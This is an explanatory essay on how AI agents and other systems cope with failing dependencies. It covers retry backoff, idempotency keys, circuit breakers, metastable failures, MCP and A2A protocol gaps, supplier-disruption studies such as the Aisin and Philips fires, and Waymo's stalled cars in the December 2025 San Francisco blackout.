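Exponential backoff, which multiplies the pause after every attempt, needs a maximum pause. If the purchasing agent starts retrying the price tool at 4:30, with pauses of 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, its eighth retry comes at about 4:38 and its ninth at 4:47. If the tool recovered at 4:39, the agent would find out only after the second supplier's 4:45 cutoff. With a maximum pause of 60 seconds, it would find out within a minute.

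Backoff alone doesn't stop callers from retrying at the same moment. Suppose an outage cuts off 1,000 agents at once and each waits 8 seconds before retrying. The tool receives 1,000 requests together and may fail again. If each agent picks a random pause between 0 and 16 seconds, they still wait 8 seconds on average, but the tool receives about 62 requests a second. Engineers call this randomness jitter. Brooker writes in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, an AWS post updated in 2023, that most AWS software development kits now support it.

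Even with a maximum pause and jitter, callers can keep retrying indefinitely, so AWS usually limits the number of attempts too. Its software development kits also have a retry quota, which works like a bucket of tokens. Calls can retry freely while tokens remain, but only at a fixed rate once the bucket is empty. A long outage soon uses up the tokens, while an occasional failure uses very few.

### Idempotency keys and compensating actions

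Retrying an order is safe only if the supplier can recognise the repeat. The unique order number in the earlier examples, which engineers call an idempotency key, makes this possible. *Key insights from Amazon Builder Library* (Gulati, 2021) explains that AWS services also store the details of the first request and return an error if the same key arrives with different details.

This check is especially useful with language models. Ordinary software can easily resend an identical request, but a model that rewrites its order may change the quantity or delivery address. If it also makes up a new key, the supplier receives a second valid order. The harness should therefore create the key, save the exact request and resend it without involving the model.

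A task with several steps can also stop halfway. Suppose the purchasing agent has reserved the laptops and paid for them when the courier's system stops responding. The agent can undo the completed steps by refunding the payment and then releasing the reservation, which are called compensating actions. It should also cancel the courier booking, in case it succeeded and only the reply was lost.

Undoing completed steps with compensating actions, such as refunds, avoids the need in two-phase commit to keep anything locked while waiting for a coordinator. But others can see the unfinished state, such as a payment that appears in the accounts and then disappears. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends running agents' recovery steps in workflow software that supports retries and compensating actions. A refund request may also go unanswered, so it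 needs its own idempotency key and retries. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be reversed, and the agent should leave those until last where it can.

### Circuit breakers and separate resources

Backoff slows down the retries of one request, but new requests keep arriving. A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing tool altogether for a while. It has three states, which AWS's agent guidance describes with example thresholds:

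- **Normal.** Calls go through while the breaker counts failures. It blocks the tool if half of the calls in 60 seconds fail, or if five in a row time out.
- **Blocked.** Every call fails immediately, without reaching the tool.
- **Probing.** After 30 seconds, the breaker lets a few calls through. It returns to normal if they succeed and blocks the tool again if they fail.

The guidance describes such cutoffs as the most effective way to keep one failure from spreading. But AWS's article on timeouts warns that circuit breakers create a separate mode of operation that is hard to test and can considerably lengthen recovery, and it prefers the retry quota. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, answers "maybe", depending on the problem.

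Circuit breakers work well when a tool is completely down, but they are cruder when only part of it has failed. If a price tool covers ten sellers and the data feed from the most popular one breaks, the breaker may also block access to the other nine.

A circuit breaker stops calls to a service after repeated failures, but a single agent may make too few calls to trigger it in time. AWS recommends storing the breaker's state where every agent can read it. This lets the agents combine their evidence of failures, although a false alarm then stops them all. The calls that test whether the service has recovered should be harmless, such as price queries rather than orders.

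Engineers also limit how much of a shared resource any one dependency can use. Suppose a service has 100 connections and handles 50 requests a second, five of which need the price tool. If the tool stops responding and the timeout is 30 seconds, the stuck calls take up all 100 connections in about 20 seconds, and the other 45 requests a second fail too. If price queries can use at most 20 connections, the rest of the service keeps working. Shortening the timeout to 2 seconds would also help, because only about ten calls would be stuck at once.

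### Metastable failures, in which overload outlasts its cause

A brief problem can leave a system overloaded long after the problem has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* and described it as much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how a system becomes vulnerable. A database can handle 300 requests a second. Its operators add a cache, a store of recent answers, which handles 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database receives up to ten times the load it can handle. The cache may then be unable to refill, because it needs answers from the overloaded database.

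Retries can keep a system overloaded after a surge in demand has ended. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Callers resend any request that has gone four steps without a reply. The system recovered from a small surge in demand, but after a larger one the backlog kept growing and useful work collapsed, even though demand had returned to 30.

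The server can process only 35 requests per step, so when its backlog is well above 140, each new request waits more than four steps and callers send it at least twice. The 30 new requests per step become at least 60, and much of the server's capacity goes to repeats of requests it has already answered. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes another simulation, in which the queue had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load fell.

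Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that exponential backoff ended the failure, but they prefer having the server process original requests before retries, which works without adding delay. They also note that limiting the number of retries does not by itself remove the danger. In their example, even one retry per request would produce 60 requests per step. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends limiting retries or elapsed time to avoid such backlogs. A limit does reduce the overload, but a server running at 86% of its capacity has little room for any retries.

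Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports to find out how often this happens. They studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures. Engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes, accounted for about 45% of the triggers. The outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. To recover, operators often had to turn away legitimate requests until the system caught up.

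Brooker (2021) objects that Bronson and colleagues overstate the novelty of their idea, since control engineers and operations researchers have long known about similar problems. That affects who deserves credit but doesn't change what an agent should do. When a shared tool has been failing for several minutes, an agent that stops retrying may help it recover.

### Gray failures, which monitors miss

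In a gray failure, a service passes its monitoring checks but doesn't work for its users. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020), which discusses a 2017 paper, describes a service whose monitoring probes run inside its own data centre. The probes succeed even though users outside have spent an hour trying to get requests through an overwhelmed firewall. Li and Huang say that subtle faults like this, rather than clean crashes, tend to cause the major breakdowns in cloud systems.

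An agent should trust the results of its own recent calls more than a status page. Sending a query over a different network can help locate the fault.

Simple health checks have the same weakness. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 version of MCP removed "ping", a message that only tested whether the other side would respond. Removing it loses little because a successful ping never showed that the price tool could return a price.

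### The dispute over fallbacks

AWS has published apparently conflicting advice about what to do when retries fail. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks, but AWS's guidance for agents lists having no fallback for a failed tool as a common mistake.

Gabrielson's main example is an outage of Amazon's shopping site around 2001. The site had begun to show shipping speeds, which it looked up in a supply-chain database. The database couldn't keep up, so engineers put a cache on every web server. If a server's cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every server queried the database, which locked up. A fault that should have hidden only the shipping speeds took down the entire site. Amazon's warehouses worldwide relied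 on the same database, so they stopped too.

He argues from cases like this that engineers rarely run fallback code, so its bugs can stay hidden for years. The code is also hard to test, because the trigger may be many machines failing together. And a fallback is usually worse than the main method in some way, or it would be the main method. In 2001, the direct route had less capacity, which was what the site needed when the caches failed.

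His preferred alternatives are to make the main method more reliable, to return the error to the caller, and to send out data before anyone needs it. AWS, for example, delivers login credentials to machines in advance, and they stay valid for many hours. Another option is to use both the main method and the backup all the time. This tests the backup regularly, so a failure of the main method doesn't trigger code that nobody has run for months.

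AWS's agent guidance recommends that critical tools fall back first to a second tool, then to reduced service, and finally to a person, with the order stored in a central registry. Another model can replace a failed language model, and a single agent can replace a failed team of agents. The guidance also recommends that each fallback notify users when quality has dropped.

The two positions are compatible if the fallback meets certain conditions. The purchasing agent can reasonably use a second price catalogue if that catalogue doesn't share the first one's fault, can handle the extra queries, and is only a little more expensive or somewhat less up to date. The agent should name the catalogue it used so that the finance manager can judge the prices. Sending the second catalogue a small share of routine queries every day would show whether it still works.

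The same fallback is dangerous if every agent switches to it at once. If 1,000 agents each make one price query a minute, and their shared registry sends them all to a second catalogue that can handle 100 queries a minute, they will overload it within minutes, much as Amazon's web servers overloaded the database. The registry needs to limit how many agents can switch. Escalation to a person, the last step in the chain, can be overloaded too, since a finance manager who receives 200 escalations in an hour can't review them properly.

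Handing back the task is better when the alternative could repeat an action or change who bears the risk. If the first supplier may have accepted the order, the agent should find out before ordering elsewhere. A cheaper backup model may be good enough to summarise prices but not to negotiate a contract.

### What MCP and A2A specify

Agents can apply these methods only as far as the protocols they use allow. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) covers timeouts and cancelled calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension for long jobs, in which the server returns a task number and the client checks back for the result. They leave important decisions to whoever builds or runs the agent:

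| Event | What MCP specifies | What remains to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A call gets no reply | The client should set a timeout, then cancel and stop waiting. Progress messages may restart the clock, but there should be an overall maximum | The length of the timeout |
| The client cancels a call | The server should stop work, unless it has finished or can't stop | How to find out whether the action happened |
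| The web connection breaks | The server must treat this as a cancellation. The client must send the call again as a new request | Whether sending it again is safe |
| A long task needs input | The task pauses until the client supplies an answer | How long to wait for a person |
| A long task passes its stated lifetime | The server may mark it as failed and later delete it | Where else to look for the result |

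Together, these rules can cause problems when the call places an order. Suppose the purchasing agent times out at 4:40 and cancels just after the supplier's system has accepted the order. The protocol recommends that the client ignore any reply that arrives after a cancellation, so the agent may discard the confirmation. The agent should look up the order before it does anything else.

Broken connections have become a bigger problem in MCP. Since the July 2026 version, clients can no longer reconnect over the web and collect messages they missed. A resent call must have a new request number, so that number can't serve as an idempotency key. The tool's designer has to provide a separate field for one.

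The extension for long tasks solves part of the problem. The server must create the task before it returns the task number, and the client should save the number so that it can resume checking after a crash. But if the reply containing the number gets lost, the client can't ask about the task. TinyFish's *MCP's new Tasks primitive formalizes the handoff problem* pointed out this gap in an earlier version of the extension. In the current version, the server still chooses the number, and clients can no longer list their tasks. Removing the list prevents one client from seeing another's tasks, but it also removes a way to find a lost one.

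Two of the status labels can also mislead an agent. "Completed" covers a tool call that returned an error message, so a harness that reads only the status could record a rejected order as a success. A server that acknowledges a request to cancel a task doesn't have to stop the work, which may still end as "completed". The protocol allows an agent to delete its records as soon as it requests cancellation, but an agent that does this may miss an order that went through.

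A2A also lets one agent cancel a task it has given to another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 has an operation for listing tasks, which MCP's extension lacks. A2A's task states make some silences easier to interpret. If the supplier's agent reports that it needs authorisation, the purchasing agent should contact the finance manager rather than wait or retry. The purchasing agent still has to set its own deadline, because this discount ends at 5 p.m. and no general protocol can supply that fact.

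### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American services failed within about a week. A Microsoft outage cut users off from email and other Microsoft 365 services. The Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for four hours. JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble using their accounts, and United Airlines briefly delayed flights.

Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports the organisations' explanations. Microsoft cited a months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity, and its servers became overwhelmed during recovery. The FAA said that a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Chase blamed an internal software bug, and United cited only a technology problem. One engineer told Walker that the incidents had very little in common.

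Some of the outages may have shared an indirect cause. AI models were finding security flaws faster than before, and companies were rushing to fix them. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly implemented fixes to the banking outages and to one at the National Security Agency. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) attributes the wider run of failures to routine work, including a router installation and a disaster recovery test.

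It is also plausible that the outages came close together by coincidence. Downdetector, which collects users' reports of problems, received nearly 6 million from the US in the seven days to November 16, the highest weekly total in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, compared with a typical five. If major outages happen independently at that typical rate, about one week in nine will have three or more.

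These possibilities affect an agent's backup plan differently. Microsoft 365 services share infrastructure, so if the purchasing agent emails the finance manager through Outlook and its backup is a message through another Microsoft 365 service, one outage can block both. Several banks rushing to fix similar flaws can fail in the same week without sharing any equipment, so a second bank is a weaker backup than it seems. If the failures were a coincidence, a second bank is as good a backup as before. An agent can't tell which possibility explains an outage while it is happening, but it can check whether its backup is working before relying on it.

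### What incident reports can show

Incident reports are most useful for explaining how a failure developed. Amazon's account of its 2001 failure traces each step from the failed caches to the stopped warehouses, which a count of outages would not show. Researchers can also test such explanations by reproducing the failures, as Huang and colleagues did for different types of metastable failure in three example applications. Their results are stronger evidence for the mechanism than the reports alone.

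The reports are a poorer guide to frequency because companies mostly publish them after serious outages. They also vary in detail, so Huang and colleagues had to judge which failures were metastable, and marked some as only plausible. Their finding that retries sustained more than half of the cases therefore applies to severe, well-documented metastable failures, not to outages in general. The brief statements after the November outages are even weaker evidence, because "a technology problem" could describe almost any cause.

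Incident reports also don't show how often a method worked. If backoff and a retry quota keep a brief fault from spreading, there may be no incident to report. To measure that benefit, researchers would need records from ordinary days, such as the retry rates that AWS monitors for its own services.

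## What happens to firms that lose a supplier

Outage reports rarely give figures for the businesses that depended on the failed service. Researchers have better records of manufacturers that lost a supplier to a fire, storm or earthquake. Accounts of two fires describe what managers did in the first hours and weeks, and two large statistical studies measure the average loss. These firms faced the same choices as the purchasing agent, but they had days or weeks to make them.

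### The Aisin fire of 1997

On 1 February 1997, a fire broke out at a factory in Kariya, Japan, owned by the car-parts maker Aisin Seiki. The factory was Toyota's only source of proportioning valves, which control the pressure on a car's rear brakes and help prevent skidding. Each valve cost at most 1,400 yen, but nearly every Toyota needed one. Aisin made 32,500 a day for Toyota and other carmakers, on special-purpose machines that could take months to replace.

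Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997), in *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*, reconstructed the recovery from interviews with managers at six of the companies involved, less than two months after the fire. Toyota used just-in-time production, in which parts arrive shortly before the assembly line needs them, so it held little stock. Nishiguchi and Beaudet put the supply of valves at two or three days, but Reitman (1997), in *Toyota Motor Shows Its Mettle After Fire Destroys Parts Plant*, reported that most Toyota plants kept only a four-hour supply. The larger figure may include valves elsewhere in the supply chain. Toyota closed 20 of its 30 assembly lines on Monday and nearly all of them on Tuesday and Wednesday.

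Aisin's managers set up an emergency unit at 5:30 a.m., while the factory was still burning, and contacted Toyota immediately. An hour later they split the unit into teams, one of which looked for other places to make the valves. By Sunday, Aisin was faxing design drawings to companies that had agreed to help. One of them, Taiho Kogyo, had heard about the fire on the radio and called to volunteer.

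In all, 62 firms took on valve production, while many others declined because they lacked the equipment or skills. Most of the 62 had never made this valve, and one, the sewing-machine manufacturer Brother, had never made a car part. They had to use general-purpose machine tools, which were much slower than Aisin's. The drawings left out details that newcomers needed, and Aisin's engineers could offer little advice because they knew only their own special machines. Aisin added 550 phones within days but still couldn't keep up with the calls.

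Koritsu Sangyo, a small firm with 320 employees, was the first to succeed. It finished a prototype on Monday and began volume production on Tuesday. Denso, with 56,500 employees, delivered its first prototype on Wednesday. Koritsu had supplied Aisin for decades and sent its junior managers there for training, so it needed few explanations. Denso's engineers then solved many of the production problems, and Aisin passed on their solutions at meetings with the other firms. The firms sent their valves to Aisin, which inspected every one before it went to a carmaker.

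The first assembly plants reopened on Thursday, 6 February. By the following Monday, the Toyota group was making 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day, and a week later it reached the 15,500 it had planned. Aisin was still making less than 10% of the valves when Toyota's production recovered, and did not return to nearly full output until the end of March.

The fire cost Aisin 7.8 billion yen. Toyota lost production of about 70,000 vehicles, worth 160 billion yen in revenue, but said it made up most of them through overtime and holiday shifts. Nishiguchi and Beaudet considered a loss of 20 to 30 billion yen unavoidable, partly because setting up the temporary production lines was expensive. Other carmakers that used the same valve did better or worse depending on their stock and flexibility. Mitsubishi had about two days' supply and closed some lines. Isuzu, which had five days' supply, and Suzuki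 both gave priority to models that didn't use Aisin's valve, and neither company's production suffered.

The helpers began work without agreeing on payment. Aisin later reimbursed their direct costs, and Toyota paid its main suppliers a bonus of 1% of their January to March sales to the company, more than 15 billion yen in total. But the suppliers also had selfish reasons to help. They were losing money every day that Toyota stayed shut, and they could have lost future orders if they had refused.

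Nishiguchi and Beaudet attribute the fast recovery mainly to skills that the firms had built over years of solving problems together. They add that low stocks help build those skills, because even a small fault quickly needs fixing. This is plausible, but we can't tell from one successful recovery how much the skills mattered compared with Toyota's money and bargaining power. The valve was also a mature product with no valuable secrets in its design, whereas few firms could have improvised an advanced computer chip in three days.

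### The Philips fire of 2000

In March 2000, a small fire broke out at a Philips chip plant in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Staff put it out before the fire brigade arrived. Two rival phone makers, Nokia and Ericsson, together bought 40% of the plant's chips, and both were about to release new phones that needed them, according to a case study by Walker and Wilson.

The plant's managers promised that production would be back up to speed in a few days. In fact, smoke and soot damage stopped it for months. The company history Ericsson's *The problem with mobile phones* and the case study describe two very different responses:

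| | Nokia | Ericsson |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew | News quickly reached senior managers | A low-level technician knew, but did not tell his supervisors until early April |
| What the firm did | Began redesigning its circuit board at once, and sent managers to Philips' head office to demand extra resources | Increased its own production of the chipsets in Sweden |
| What it lost | No phone production | An estimated 7 million phones |

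Nokia responded well without a better forecast than Ericsson's because it acted as though the plant might not reopen within the promised few days. If the plant had reopened on time, Nokia would have wasted some engineering work and a trip to Amsterdam, a small loss compared with missing the launch of a new phone. Moving first probably also helped because both firms wanted the same scarce chips, so Nokia may have succeeded partly by taking supply that Ericsson needed.

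Ericsson's shortfall of 7 million phones is only an estimate, but it is a better measure of the damage from the fire than the 24 billion Swedish kronor its mobile phone division lost in 2000. Half of that loss was restructuring costs, and the board was also worried about the phones themselves, including their battery life and design.

### US firms whose suppliers were hit by disasters

Case studies, like outage reports, are a poor guide to what usually happens. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, used natural disasters to estimate the average effect on customers, because which suppliers a disaster hits has nothing to do with how well their customers are run.

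"Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks" (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) compares the sales growth of firms that had a supplier in a disaster area with that of firms that did not. It covers 41 major US disasters between 1978 and 2013, such as hurricanes, floods and blizzards, each of which lasted less than 30 days and caused more than $1 billion in damage. It identifies suppliers through a rule that requires listed US companies to name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, which gives a sample of 2,051 customer firms.

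The suppliers' sales growth fell by about 3 to 5 percentage points in the three quarters after a disaster. Their customers' growth fell by about 2 to 3 points, with the largest drop a year after. This is a large effect, since average growth was about 10% and the suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' cost of goods sold. Customers' sales did not later rise above their usual path, which suggests that customers lost sales rather than postponed them. Their share prices also fell by about 1%.

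The damage depended on how hard the input was to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured this in three ways:

| Sign that a supplier is hard to replace | Fall in customer's sales growth, hard-to-replace supplier | Fall in customer's sales growth, other supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Its industry makes specialised goods rather than standard ones | 5.0 points | 0.2 points |
| It spends heavily on research and development | 3.9 points | 1.8 points |
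| It holds many recent patents | 3.9 points | 2.0 points |

All three measures show an effect in the same direction, but only the first shows a clear difference. The other two are less direct, because a firm can spend heavily on research and still sell a part that others also make.

Losses also spread to the customer's other suppliers. When a disaster hit one supplier, sales growth at the others fell by 3.8 points, even though the disaster had not touched them. A carmaker that can't get brake valves builds fewer cars, so it also needs fewer seats. Barrot and Sauvagnat estimated that, among the firms in their sample, each $1 of sales lost by a supplier led to $2.40 of lost sales for its customers.

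A hurricane could also hurt the customer directly, for example by damaging its own factories, so the study excluded pairs of firms within 300 miles of each other and controlled for disasters that hit the customer's own workforce. It also found no effect from disasters that hit former or future suppliers, which suggests that the damage spread through the trading relationship. The study locates each firm by its headquarters, where suppliers had on average 60% of their employees. That probably makes the estimates too low, because some disasters hit a head office but spared the factories.

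### The Japanese earthquake of 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami devastated the north-east coast of Japan and caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the economic damage across the country, including to firms that had never dealt directly with anyone in the disaster area.

They used records from a credit-reporting agency that covers about half of all Japanese firms, including most of those with more than five employees. Their panel had about 750,000 firms, 20,861 of them in the disaster area. For each firm elsewhere, they counted how many supplier-customer links separated it from the nearest disaster-area firm before the earthquake. A direct customer is one link downstream, and a customer's customer is two. They compared these firms with others in the same prefecture and industry that were at least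 five links away from any disaster-area firm.

| Position relative to a disaster-area firm | Fall in sales growth in the following year |
|---|---|
| Customer | 3.8 points |
| Customer's customer | 2.8 points |
| Four links downstream | 2.1 points |
| Supplier | 3.1 points |
| Supplier's supplier | 2.1 points |
| Four links upstream | 1.0 points |

Before the earthquake, growth did not differ significantly between these groups. The pattern also appeared in western Japan, which runs on a separate electricity frequency and so escaped the power shortages. When Carvalho and colleagues replaced the real trading links with random ones, the effects almost disappeared. However, the direct losses shrank to about 2.3 points among firms with a single plant, so the main estimates may include some damage to customers' own plants in the disaster area.

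The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. Using an economic model, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points the following year. Without trading links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the reduction would have been 0.21 points.

The two studies differ on how easily firms replace inputs. The US results fit a model in which firms can hardly substitute one supplier's input for another's, while the Japanese estimates imply that some substitution was possible. This may be partly because the US customers were large listed companies observed every quarter, while the Japanese firms were mostly small and observed once a year.

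### When to hold stock and when to keep a second supplier

A firm can prepare for the loss of a supplier by holding stock or by buying from a more reliable supplier. It can also reroute orders after the failure, or accept the loss. *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies for Managing Supply Chain Disruption Risks* (Tomlin, 2006) compares these options in a model with one product and two suppliers, a reliable one and a cheaper, unreliable one.

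The best choice depends on how long each disruption lasts as well as on the total downtime. Suppose the cheap supplier is unavailable for 20 days in every 400, either in twenty separate one-day outages or in a single 20-day outage. With invented prices, a day without parts costs the firm $2,000, and holding one day's stock costs $10 a day. The reliable supplier charges an extra $60 a day for regular orders. For emergency orders, it charges an extra $300 a day and needs three days to start.

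| Response | Cost over 400 days, twenty 1-day outages | Cost over 400 days, one 20-day outage |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the loss | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Hold enough stock to cover each outage | $4,000 | $80,000 |
| Always buy from the reliable supplier | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Reroute orders after the failure | $40,000 | $11,100 |

Holding stock is the cheapest option for short outages because the firm can use one day's worth of stock twenty times, refilling it between outages. For the long outage, the firm needs 20 days' worth and uses it only once. The reliable supplier costs the same in both cases. This is the intuition behind Tomlin's finding that, for the same total downtime, a reliable supplier becomes more attractive than stock as disruptions become rarer and longer. If a day without parts cost only $1,000, accepting the long outage would be cheaper than always using the reliable supplier.

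Rerouting is possible only if the reliable supplier can increase its output. Tomlin found that it is often part of the best strategy and can greatly reduce costs. But for a given total downtime, preparing in advance tends to be better than rerouting when disruptions are rare. Rerouting does better in my example because I assume a backup that always has room and costs nothing until the firm needs it. In Tomlin's model, combining stock with some regular orders from the reliable supplier can be best when the cheap supplier has limited capacity or the firm will pay extra to avoid a large loss.

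Stock also has to stay useful. The Tuck School of Business's *Better Decisions Through Science*, which quotes Tomlin, contrasts medicines, which stay on the market for years, with fashion, which soon goes out of date.

### Time-to-recover and time-to-survive

Supply-chain planners use two measures to find where a firm is exposed. Time-to-recover is how long it takes to restore an input after a disruption. Time-to-survive is how long the firm can keep meeting demand without that input. If time-to-recover is longer, the difference is how long the firm will be unable to meet demand.

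Suppose a firm needs 14 days to restore its supply of a part and has enough stock for 9. It will have no parts for the last 5 days, which at $2,000 a day will cost it $10,000. Five more days' stock would close the gap, as would a backup supplier that starts delivering by the end of day 9.

The backup's start-up time determines how soon the firm has to decide. If the backup needs six days to start, the firm must order by the end of day 3. If the firm believes a promise that the supplier will be back in a few days and waits until the end of day 7 to order, the first parts arrive at the end of day 13, and the backup saves one day instead of five.

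A warning three days before the failure would give the firm six days to make that decision instead of three. The firm could also build up stock before the failure. The review *Managing Disruptions to Supply Chains* cites work by Tomlin and Snyder on how a firm's best strategy changes when it has advance warning.

Rationing the nine days of stock would let the firm choose which orders to fill. It could keep a hospital supplied and delay a customer who can wait.

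Time-to-recover is hard to estimate. Managers at the Philips plant expected recovery to take a few days, but it took months. A firm may also be able to resume production before its supplier recovers. Aisin took about two months to recover from its fire, but Toyota had enough valves to resume near-normal production after nine days. A planner who used Aisin's recovery time to estimate Toyota's shortage would have greatly overestimated it.

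The same calculation applies to the purchasing agent, with times measured in minutes. Suppose the price tool fails at 4:30 and takes 25 minutes to restore, and the finance manager accepts saved prices that are up to 15 minutes old. If the agent saved prices just before the failure, it has no acceptable prices between 4:45 and 4:55, so it should start looking for another catalogue well before 4:45.

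### What carries over to AI agents

None of these studies involved AI agents, so the lessons for agents are inferences. Simulated businesses in which an agent loses a supplier test these lessons more directly.

Spare capacity is likely to matter for agents too. The firms that helped Toyota could free up machine tools by moving other work elsewhere. The company should check the login and query limit for a second price catalogue in advance, because at 4:40 there may be no one available to fix an expired account.

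Early warning also seems to matter for AI agents. If a company divides a purchase among several agents, the one that contacts the supplier is like Ericsson's technician, because it is the first to know that the supplier has stopped responding but may have no authority to change the plan. It should tell the coordinating agent straight away, even if it keeps retrying. Messaging another agent is far less disruptive than interrupting a manager, so a few false alarms are acceptable.

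Knowing about substitutes in advance may be the most useful preparation. Koritsu was faster than Denso because it already understood Aisin's methods. A company's registry of fallbacks could also hold the details each substitute needs, such as product codes and delivery terms. The agent should also check a substitute's work, as Aisin did with every valve. It could first query the second catalogue for a few prices that the agent already knows.

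Barrot and Sauvagnat's results suggest that a company should start with the counterparts that are hardest to replace, not the ones it uses most. The purchasing agent may query the price tool a hundred times a day and need the finance manager only once, but the manager's approval is much harder to replace.

The goodwill in the Aisin case may not carry over to AI agents. The helpers expected to do business with Toyota for years, so they could start work before discussing payment. A supplier's agent that has never dealt with the company has no such reason to help, so the company would need a contract that guarantees emergency capacity.

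The supply-chain models also don't cover how quickly agents, unlike factories, can switch suppliers. Switching in seconds shortens the time they go without a supplier but leaves people less time to catch a bad decision. Nokia gained from acting weeks before Ericsson, but if every buyer's agent reacts within a second, speed will probably be less of an advantage, and the supplier's limits on each customer will matter more than who asked first.

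Copying an agent also costs little. Toyota couldn't keep a duplicate of Aisin, but a company can restart a crashed agent from a copy within seconds if it has saved the agent's work. Restarting doesn't help if the fault is in the model or its instructions, and it can't produce more laptops. Storing information costs almost nothing, so the main drawback is that it may be out of date. Laptop prices from an hour ago may be fine, but a stock level from an hour ago could already be wrong.

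The biggest mismatch is that agents' providers often share a cloud, so a second supplier may be less reliable than the one in Tomlin's model. We can't estimate the losses from a shared failure using the disaster studies. Barrot and Sauvagnat left out customers close to the affected supplier, and Carvalho and colleagues left out firms elsewhere in the four worst-hit prefectures. Those exclusions helped them separate losses that spread through trade from direct damage, but also removed many cases in which a firm and its supplier were hit together.

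## Robotaxi fleets that stalled in 2025 and 2026

A robotaxi drives itself, but its software can request help from people in a remote centre when its confidence in a decision is low. In December 2025, those people fell behind on requests during a blackout in San Francisco, and cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stood in the road waiting for answers. Three months later, at least 100 cars run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. The San Francisco case is much better documented because a state regulator questioned Waymo and the city filed its own account.

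### How Waymo's cars handled dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. In some cases the software also asks a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car stays where it is until the helper answers, which is usually promptly.

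Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published soon after the outage, described these confirmations as a precaution from the company's early deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that Saturday, but they sent so many confirmation requests close together that a backlog formed.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more by a car that can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, which in some cases was already parked out of the way of traffic.

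Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops may include some caused by congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or an ordinary difficult merge rather than by dark traffic lights, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. The figure counts stops, and the average was just under two per car. A summary of a later hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were in the area.

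Even if all those stops had happened at dark lights, fewer than a quarter of the crossings would have involved a stop. But the total counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. At the March 2026 hearing, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for its fleet.

### What the city recorded

San Francisco's transport, emergency, fire and police departments gave their account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). They identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The two accounts fit together as follows:

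| Time | Waymo's account | SFMTA's account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Cars detect the first dark lights and have no notable trouble with them for some hours | |
| 2:20 | | The first fire crew at the burning substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
| 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power | Around now, emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline |
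| 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down | |
| 5:14 | | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 | | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the recall | Staff call again about the car blocking the ambulance |
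| 6:00 to 8:00 | | The largest number of incident reports arrives |

A car first blocked a fire crew almost three hours before requests surged, so the backlog can't explain every problem that day. That car may have stopped because of the fire scene.

Suspending the service didn't clear the streets quickly either. An empty car still has to reach a parking place or a depot, and in a blackout it may have to cross more intersections with dark traffic lights on the way. Recalling hundreds of cars at once may have added requests to the queue, but neither account gives the figures needed to check this.

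Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city's records show at least four such incidents. The city's figure is probably too low because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. Seven of the 42 reports involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

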